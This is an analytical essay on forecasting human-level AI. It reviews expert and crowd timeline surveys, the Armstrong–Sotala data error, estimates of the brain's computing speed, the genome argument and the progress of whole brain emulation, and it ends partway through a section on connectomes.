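The bet is still open. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put it to users of Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts. In October 2025, the combined forecast of 525 participants gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance of winning. On a separate question about when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median date was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That median implies only slightly better than even odds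 before 2030. Either the forecasters think the bet's test is much easier, or the two answers aren't very consistent.

If Kurzweil wins, he will have made an impressive forecast, 27 years ahead and against an informed opponent. But the bet only covers conversation. A machine could chat convincingly for two hours and still be unable to run a research project for six months, so he could win without human-level AI existing.

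### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used data to test the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature published since 1950, and 95 of these predictions gave a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year with 50% probability if there was one, and the median of a survey. Michie's whole survey therefore counts as one prediction, the same as a journalist's guess. If an author gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

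The predictions often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 fell 16 to 25 years after they were made, more than in any comparable period. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the cynical theory that people predict AI just in time to save them from death, and it did badly. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

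Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts did no better than non-experts at predicting when AI would arrive. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The two distributions looked almost identical, and Armstrong and Sotala took this as a strong hint that both groups were guessing in similar ways.

This comparison rests on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the public spreadsheet has a column for how each author reached the prediction, but none for whether the author was an expert. In that column, 62 entries read "expert authority", which seems to mean that the prediction relied on expert intuition without further argument. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read these entries as a list of experts, and they agreed that there was an error. Kurzweil, Good and the roboticists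 Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec all appear in both the supposed expert and non-expert groups, because they gave reasons for some predictions and not for others.

Armstrong then counted the predictions again by profession. The table shows how many of each group's predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, a wider range than the original paper used, and how many fell more than 75 years ahead.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
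|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Researchers working on general AI are about as optimistic as futurists, other AI researchers are more cautious, and outsiders are more cautious still, though Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse. The correction removes an argument that AI researchers know nothing, but it doesn't show that they know more than outsiders. Nobody can say which group is the most accurate until more of the forecast dates have passed. People who think general AI is near are also more likely to choose to work on it, which could explain the top row even if those researchers have no special insight.

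After the correction, every group except the outsiders still tended to say "about twenty years". This may well be a bias, since twenty years is close enough to sound important and far enough away to be safe. But a reasonable person could also keep giving the same answer. If someone thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, their median date will be twenty years away for as long as it hasn't arrived. Under that assumption, the chance of still waiting halves every twenty years and is one in eight after sixty, so the wait since the 1960s is evidence against such a forecaster, but not overwhelming evidence.

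Armstrong and Sotala had better reasons to distrust experts here than their comparison. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive is forecasting a machine that has never existed and may wait decades to learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", steady work that project managers can schedule, from "insight", which they can't. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and they suggested that because the problem was so old, a solution probably wasn't close. Fourteen years later Alpöge announced his proof with Claude. If it holds up, it will illustrate their point that insights can't be scheduled, but count against their guess that a solution wasn't close.

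### What researchers expect now

Surveys also reach people who would never have published a date, which avoids one problem with the older data. The largest series comes from AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error, has led four rounds of it, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey results, which appeared in September 2026. In December 2024 AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people invited by mistake. The sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they came out, a long time in this field.

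AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2016 survey, respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. An estimate that moves 17 years in about two years can't have been very reliable. The new estimate is presumably better informed, but we should expect it to move again.

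AI Impacts asked another group of respondents when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. This is odd because a machine that beats people at every task must also beat them at every occupation, so full automation should become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may well have had deployment in mind, but the definition requires only that such machines could be built. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts also finds it unclear why the gap is so large.

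In the 2023 round the two dates were 2047 and 2116, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that earlier surveys had shown the same discrepancy. My best guess is that "every task" makes people think of software, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers, but nobody has established this.

AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it will happen by a fixed year. Both questions should give the same curve of probability over time, but people asked about fixed years tend to give answers that imply later dates.

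The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, practised forecasters and the public for specific numerical predictions and later scores them, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records. Together, the experts' two answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

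Forecasts on Metaculus are much earlier. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a median date of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. The weaker standard requires a system to pass a few tests of conversation, reasoning and school mathematics, and to play a video game. The stronger one also requires it to assemble a complicated model car, so robotics accounts for part of the four-year gap.

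The publication Cybernews also got fairly early dates when it surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

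| Who answered | What they were dating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | A wide range of tasks at a trained person's level | 3–5 years away |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |
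| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Looser definitions mostly go with earlier dates, but they can't explain all the differences in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard leaves out physical work, so it should be easier to meet than AI Impacts' "every task". Yet its panel gave a later date, even though it was surveyed more than a year after AI Impacts' respondents, so the two groups must differ too. Any single date quoted as "what experts think" therefore depends on both the definition and the experts chosen.

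### Have the sceptics done better?

Allen and Greaves ended their 2011 article by predicting that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. Taken literally, this forecast is very safe, because it can't be proved wrong before then, and people could still be wondering in 2100 even if human-level AI had existed for decades.

Allen and Greaves argued that human-level software must wait for a deep understanding of human cognition. Developers have since built systems that write programs and prove theorems without that understanding. This doesn't show that the same methods will produce human-level AI, but it weakens their main reason for expecting a long wait. Kapor, by contrast, bet money on a sceptical forecast with a deadline, and he deserves credit for that whoever wins.

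Expert panels have also made forecasts that proved too cautious. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters gave 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Portfolio adds that this median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

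These forecasters had good reason to be accurate and no product to sell, so their misses are a reason to move the panel's dates for AGI somewhat earlier. How much earlier depends on how well benchmarks track the ability to do real work. A forecaster could greatly underestimate AI progress on mathematics contests and still be about right on AGI.

### What a record can show

A single forecast with a probability attached is hard to refute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system powerful enough to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. If no such system exists by then, Clark can fairly reply that he gave that outcome a 40% chance.

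The result would still be evidence of how well Clark forecasts. Suppose a sceptic had given the same event 10%, against Clark's 60%. The odds that Clark is the better forecaster would rise sixfold (0.6/0.1) if it happens and fall by a little more than half (0.4/0.9) if it doesn't. A success would therefore be stronger evidence than a failure, provided that people can agree on whether the event has happened. Agreement is difficult because the forecast is about what a system "could" do, and a laboratory might have such a system and never let it try.

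The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median apparently rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems could beat human researchers at month-long projects. Within a few years, it will be possible to score these forecasts, at least roughly.

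Forecasts about what follows human-level AI are harder to check. In the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. If that milestone came in 2042, it might not be possible to judge the forecast until 2072. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 combines a claim about the quantity of hardware, which people will be able to check, with a claim about the transformation of human life, for which he gives no threshold.

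Vinge's singularity is the hardest forecast to score, because he holds that our models stop working there. Any detailed forecast of life afterwards would contradict him, so its success or failure can't count in his favour. But if he is right, good forecasters should become less accurate on questions one or two years ahead as the singularity approaches, and we could look for that decline beforehand. The missed mathematics forecasts are consistent with his claim, but forecasters have also misjudged plenty of technologies that led to no singularity. A real test would need the same people's scores on similar questions over many years.

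## How much would have to be invented to match the brain?

Loeb's point about neurons raises the question of how much computing a brain does. To match a brain, people need hardware fast enough to do as much computing, and a design for the software. Estimates of the speed required vary a lot, but the fastest existing computers already meet most of them. People disagree more about how to design the software.

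### How fast does the brain compute?

Researchers usually measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer, and its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Brains don't do arithmetic in this form, so it makes more sense to ask how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform the same tasks, given the right software. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than thirty experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), and summarized his findings in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you can only study a steel one. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough without learning whether 10,000 would be too.

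One approach starts from a part of the nervous system whose work computers can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the layer of neural tissue in the eye that first processes what we see. He assumed that its job was to detect edges and motion, which would take a computer about 10⁹ calculations per second. Bostrom (1997) reports in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that scaling this up to the whole brain gave 10¹⁴. The scaling is quite uncertain, because Carlsmith found that the brain is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure therefore implies anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain.

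The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion, adapting to changes in lighting, and signaling when an expected stimulus is missing. Newer neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells would need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, or 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s when scaled up to the brain. But Carlsmith considers this weak evidence, because nobody has shown that doing what the retina does requires such large networks.

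An estimate based on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, is much lower. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people recognise roughly ten images per second, so matching them would take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If the visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, scaling by neuron count gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is almost certainly too low, since the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning.

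A second approach is to count signals at synapses, the connections through which neurons affect one another. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Kurzweil used 10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

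Carlsmith thinks neurons fire far less often, about 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP per event, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed firing rate. Bostrom's count was about a thousand times higher than Moravec's, and he suggested that redundancy in the brain could explain the difference. But putting Carlsmith's firing rates into Bostrom's formula gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵, which closes most of the gap without assuming any redundancy.

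A third approach models what happens inside each neuron. Simple models need as little as 100 FLOP/s per neuron. A version of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents that produce a nerve impulse, is at the upper end of Carlsmith's range and needs up to a million FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, this again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One deep neural network that imitates a single neuron in fine detail would imply a much higher figure, about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. The dispute is over which details affect what a person can do. Carlsmith's test is whether a process inside a cell changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model can leave out or summarise any process that doesn't.

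Physics also suggests an upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP needed to match it, then no more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s should be necessary. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that the true requirement is higher.

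| Source of the estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled up | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, from Moravec's retina figure | Retina, with a range of scaling factors | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Carlsmith, from newer retina models | Retina, with a range of scaling factors | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Kurzweil | Counting synaptic events | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom | Counting synaptic events | 10¹⁷ |
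| Carlsmith | Counting synaptic events and modelling neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Landauer's principle | Energy limit | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts willing to talk to him may have favoured low numbers. But his main range may also be too high. For example, evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch, and many neurons may duplicate one another's work. Counting every switching transistor in a chip as a separate calculation would similarly overestimate what the chip can do.

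Hardware in this range already exists. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That exceeds even Bostrom's estimate, which he had expected supercomputers to reach by 2015 or 2024, depending on how fast computers improved. Kurzweil's forecast, which was about price, was less accurate. In Edge's *The Singularity*, from the early 2000s, he expected $1,000 to buy the brain's computing power in about twenty years. In 2020 an AI chip that cost about $10,000 performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought around 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 1/2,000 of his estimate for the brain.

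Besides speed, a computer also needs enough memory, and enough bandwidth to move data around. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store the strengths of all the synapses in a brain simulation. He didn't have that much, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and bandwidth, so his estimates alone can't show that any particular machine would be adequate.

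### Thirty years of brain activity

Today's AI systems learn by training, in which a program adjusts a very large set of numbers to improve its outputs. Training takes far more computing than running the finished system. One image classifier needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. Carlsmith wrote his report partly to help a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, estimate when people will be able to afford to train various AI systems.

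We can crudely compare training a language model with human learning. A brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. That is about twenty times as much, or about 630 years of brain activity at that rate.

The answer depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. Training GPT-4 took as much computation as about six years of brain activity if the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but more than 60,000 years if it runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s.

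The comparison weakens an objection, reasonable in the 1990s, that nobody could afford to give a machine as much computing as a person uses while growing up. If the brain's rate is about 10¹⁵, OpenAI had done that by 2023. GPT-4 still couldn't do the full range of intellectual work that a person can, so on that estimate it must have lacked something other than computing, such as a more efficient way of learning or more suitable data. If the brain's rate is closer to 10¹⁸, GPT-4 may simply have had too little computing.

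We can't use the sum to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because GPT-4's training began with random numbers, while a baby is born with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. A fair comparison might add some of that evolutionary work to the human total, but nobody knows how much. A large language model also trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, whereas a child can learn by touching things, moving around and seeing what happens.

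### Allen and Greaves's three routes

In their 2011 *MIT Technology Review* essay, "The Singularity Isn't Near", Allen and Greaves accepted that hardware might keep improving and focused mainly on software. In AI Impacts' account of the argument, people could get human-level software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

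They expected understanding to come slowly because of the complexity brake. In extracts collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they write that people need ever more specialised knowledge and more complex theories as they study a natural system more deeply. Their main example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is that neuroscientists find more variation among neurons the more closely they look. They also argue that scientific progress is irregular and that major discoveries don't arrive on schedule.

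Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand, so the brain's complexity is no obstacle in principle to copying it. Allen and Greaves had already tried to answer this argument, as Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts. They said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because you would also have to know how the parts work together.

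Cannon is right that nobody would need a theory of thought to copy a brain. But a copier would still have to know what each kind of part does, and a picture of a neuron doesn't show how it responds to its inputs. Carlsmith notes that researchers can't yet reliably measure this while an animal is behaving normally. Duplication therefore needs less understanding than Allen and Greaves suggested, though probably more than Cannon did. (How far researchers have got with mapping and simulating brains is a separate matter.)

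Allen and Greaves thought that AI research was nowhere near building an equivalent of the brain from scratch, and that the complexity brake applied there too. They complained that AI programs were brittle. The best medical diagnosis programs, they wrote, contained an enormous amount of knowledge about the human body but could not infer that a tightrope walker would have a good sense of balance.

The complexity brake is plausible, but it wouldn't necessarily stop progress. The neurologist Steven Novella describes a similar effect in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He imagines a technology in which each 1% improvement is ten times harder than the one before. If researchers' capacity to do the work doubles every year, each improvement comes within reach log₂10 ≈ 3.3 years after the last, so progress continues at a steady pace instead of accelerating.

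Whether researchers would understand the brain by 2045 then depends on how many steps are left, and neither side has estimated that number. AI Impacts thinks Allen and Greaves would need comparable measures of progress to support their conclusion, because slow progress and a lot left to learn don't by themselves rule out reaching that understanding by a particular date. The biologist PZ Myers similarly complains that Kurzweil never says how much we know about the brain now or how much we need to know.

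Novella's examples show how hard it is to predict where diminishing returns will set in. He thought the Human Genome Project suited Kurzweil's argument, because the last 10% of the genome was about as hard to decode as the first. His example of diminishing returns was speech recognition. Returns had been diminishing for the older methods, but speech recognition improved a great deal over the following decade, once developers turned to large neural networks and much more data.

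Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Center on Long-Term Risk) that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that machine intelligence will be hard to build. He compares the problem to flight. Historical data on engines show that people flew at about the time their engines became as powerful for their weight as bird muscle, though they understood very little about birds. A sceptic would therefore have been wrong to argue that such engines weren't enough for flight because birds had taken evolution billions of generations.

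This is a good reason not to infer difficulty from complexity alone, since evolution often produces complicated designs where simpler ones would do. But it is only one case, and powered flight is a much narrower goal than human-level AI. Even if the Wright brothers could ignore feathers, they needed to understand lift and control. Similarly, builders of AI may need to understand something about learning or reasoning without knowing how neurons do it.

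### The genome argument

Kurzweil complained in his 2011 reply that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had not responded to its arguments. One of those arguments, which is directly relevant to how much people would have to invent, uses the size of the human genome to put a limit on the complexity of the brain's innate design.

1. The genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it takes 2 bits to record, and the whole genome comes to 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes in Kurzweil's rounding.
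2. Much of this is repetition. One sequence, called Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Kurzweil estimates that compression without any loss of information would shrink the genome to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes. He equates this with a million lines of computer code.
4. An adult brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, far too many for the genome to list. The genome must therefore specify processes that start with a lot of randomness and then organise themselves, and the brain gets most of its detailed content by learning.

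Identifying which of 10¹¹ neurons a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, so listing all 10¹⁴ connections would take over 400 trillion bytes, about nine million times the size of the compressed genome. Kurzweil's own estimate of this ratio, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, is a million.

He estimated the useful information in the compressed genome at 23 million bytes in the Edge piece and at 30 to 100 million in his 2005 book, according to an extract in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*. The difference hardly affects the main point, because even the uncompressed genome is more than 500,000 times too small to list the brain's connections.

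Bostrom thought that imitating the brain would require powerful hardware, the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input. He wrote that it would be unexpectedly hard if every mental ability depended on its own hopelessly complicated inborn structure. The genome argument is most useful against this worry, because the genome limits how complicated that structure could be. Twenty-five million bytes is a lot of structure, but some commercial software is larger.

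### Myers and Novella's objections

The argument became notorious in August 2010, after Kurzweil gave a talk at the Singularity Summit. According to a press report, he predicted that people would reverse-engineer the brain within a decade, with a million lines of code, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed about the code. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, replied that the premise was "utterly false", because the brain's design is not in the genome. The genome contains molecular tools and rules for when to use them. A brain develops as billions of cells use those tools and respond to one another and their surroundings. Myers calls the genome the data and this process of development the program.

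Myers gave the example of RHEB, a protein active in the brain. It has only 184 amino acids, so on Kurzweil's accounting it would take up about 12 bytes of code. But to know what RHEB does, you have to know how it interacts with several other proteins that help control cell growth. Biologists learned this by experiment and could not have calculated it from the sequence. Myers predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to feed an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get a complete description of the protein's functions.

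That prediction held. But in late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the narrower problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, which Myers had called an essential first step. It learned from known structures, without simulating how a protein folds.

Kurzweil answered that he had said two decades, not one, and that he had never proposed to build a brain by working forwards from the genome. He said he meant only to show critics who thought a brain would take trillions of lines of code that the design was less complex than people assumed. Myers quotes this answer in a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), and rejects it. If a process keeps adding information as it runs, he argues, the amount it starts with can't limit the complexity of the result. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip wouldn't show that operating systems and computer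 games are simple, and a perfect imitation of the chip wouldn't include any games.

Information theory supports Kurzweil's argument if the brain takes in no information from outside. A few lines of code can print a million digits of pi, and although the digits look complicated, they contain no more information than the program and the machine that runs it. But a brain does take in outside information, so the argument depends on what that information is and whether engineers would have to supply it.

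Novella says a brain "prior to its interaction with the environment" does not exist. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. He is right, and Kurzweil's wording was careless. But almost any normal childhood provides these things, and engineers could provide something similar. As Bostrom points out, they could connect cameras, microphones and robot limbs to a learning system. The need for experience means the brain's design is incomplete at birth, but it doesn't greatly increase how much somebody would have to write down.

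Myers's chip example can be read the same way. It shows that a brain's hardware design leaves out most of what an adult knows, and Kurzweil accepts this point. Unlike a chip, which needs people to write its software, a child's brain acquires most of its content without anyone programming it.

The two sides also disagree about repetition in the brain. Kurzweil says that the cerebellum, which helps us learn skills such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Myers replies that every neuron of a given type is unique, and that these differences matter. Novella adds that each copy of a module has its own meaningful pattern of connections. He thinks a simple repeated pattern best describes the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a grid that corresponds to the field of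 view, and least describes the regions responsible for abstract thought.

But Myers also says that the genome doesn't specify the differences between neurons, so they must come from chance or from the brain's development and experience. If they come from chance, a different random arrangement might work just as well, and if they come from experience, a system that learns could acquire them. Either way, nobody would have to design each one. The differences would matter far more to someone who wanted to copy a particular person's brain.

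Myers and Novella have a stronger argument about cells. A genome is useless without a cell to read it, and the cell relies on chemistry that would take a programmer a great deal of work to reproduce. Proteins, for example, fold by themselves in water, but a computer has to calculate the folding. Twenty-five million bytes may therefore be the length of the design when living cells carry out the instructions, but that doesn't mean a million lines of ordinary code would do the same job. Kurzweil's conversion between the two has little support.

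A short design can also be very hard to find. There are 2^200,000,000 possible files of 25 million bytes, and hardly any of them would describe a brain. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to ours. So the genome argument is decent evidence of how much people would have to invent, but it is little help in estimating how long that would take them.

### After large language models

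Language models are a partial test of this dispute, because their design is short but they learn a great deal. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT defines and trains a small language model in about 600 lines of code. OpenAI's GPT-3, built in 2020 with much the same basic design, has 175 billion learned numbers, which take up 350 billion bytes at two bytes each. OpenAI's training code was certainly longer than Karpathy's, but even code a thousand times as long as his would be tiny next to what GPT-3 learned.

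Kurzweil attributed this arrangement to the brain. It shows that a compact learning procedure can produce very complicated abilities, but not that the brain works this way or that its procedure is equally compact. Myers's point about cells has a parallel here. Karpathy's program is short because it relies on a much larger software library, which relies on chips that took decades to develop.

Artificial neural networks loosely borrow the idea of many connected units from biology, but researchers built machines that could answer questions about a sentence without first explaining how people understand one. They still understand little about how these models work internally. Current models can also handle the tightrope walker example.

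Sceptics and optimists both misjudged what the software would require. Kurzweil, like Allen, thought that the pace of progress would depend on neuroscience. Bostrom saw more promise in systems that learn, but wrote in the 1990s that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use that method to train models with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections.

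With language models, one of Allen and Greaves's three routes, building an equivalent of the brain from scratch, no longer seems to depend on a science of cognition. But these models learned mostly from text that people wrote, so their developers could use the products of human thought without working out how brains produce it. If some abilities leave few traces in text, more of the same training may not supply them, and developers might then need some of that understanding.

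The other two routes have changed little since Allen and Greaves described them. A machine that writes good essays is not evidence that neuroscientists will soon understand the brain, and the complexity brake may be as strong there as the two claimed. Such a machine also does little to help with duplication, because copying a brain still requires finding out how its neurons connect and how each kind responds.

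## How far has copying brains neuron by neuron come?

Whole brain emulation, the most literal bottom-up route to human-level AI, means building a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain does. A good enough emulation of a human brain would be human-level AI almost by definition, even if its builders did not understand how people think. So far researchers have mapped the whole nervous systems of a worm and a fruit fly, and built models that reproduce a few of their behaviours. They have scanned about a five-hundredth of a mouse brain in similar detail, and about a millionth of a human one.

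Advocates such as Cannon therefore think this route needs engineering more than new theory. Cannon expects scanners to improve exponentially, and cites functional MRI as a sign that they will capture the brain's activity as well as its structure. Functional MRI is a poor example because it tracks slow changes in blood flow, averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons, while an emulation needs data on individual cells.

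*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style, but if you asked it about a childhood event that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

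### Scanning and tracing

To map a brain, researchers preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The resulting map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them is called a connectome. The process destroys the brain, so researchers must record any brain activity they need beforehand.

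The first connectome, published in 1986, was of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White and his colleagues spent 15 years on it, tracing the neurons with coloured pens, and found about 5,000 chemical synapses. Their map combined parts of five worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms and found that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

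In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Better software made this feasible by cutting the time people spent reconstructing one fly neuron from an average of 11.2 hours in 2018 to about 19 minutes. Proofreading the connectome still took 33 person-years.

A larger fly map, MaleCNS, appeared in the journal *Cell* in September 2026. It covers 166,700 neurons and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The project took ten years and required 44 person-years of proofreading, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026).

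Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammalian brains. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse before scanning the tissue, so the data connect wiring with activity, which is very rare. But software found the synapses, and by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The largest human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, of which the team had proofread 104 when it released the data.

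### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome is less complete than a blueprint. It amounts to a matrix A, in which the entry Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

A wiring map doesn't record how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the molecules at a synapse or the chemical signals that spread outside synapses. And a map made at one moment doesn't contain the rules by which connections change with experience, which a model needs in order to learn.

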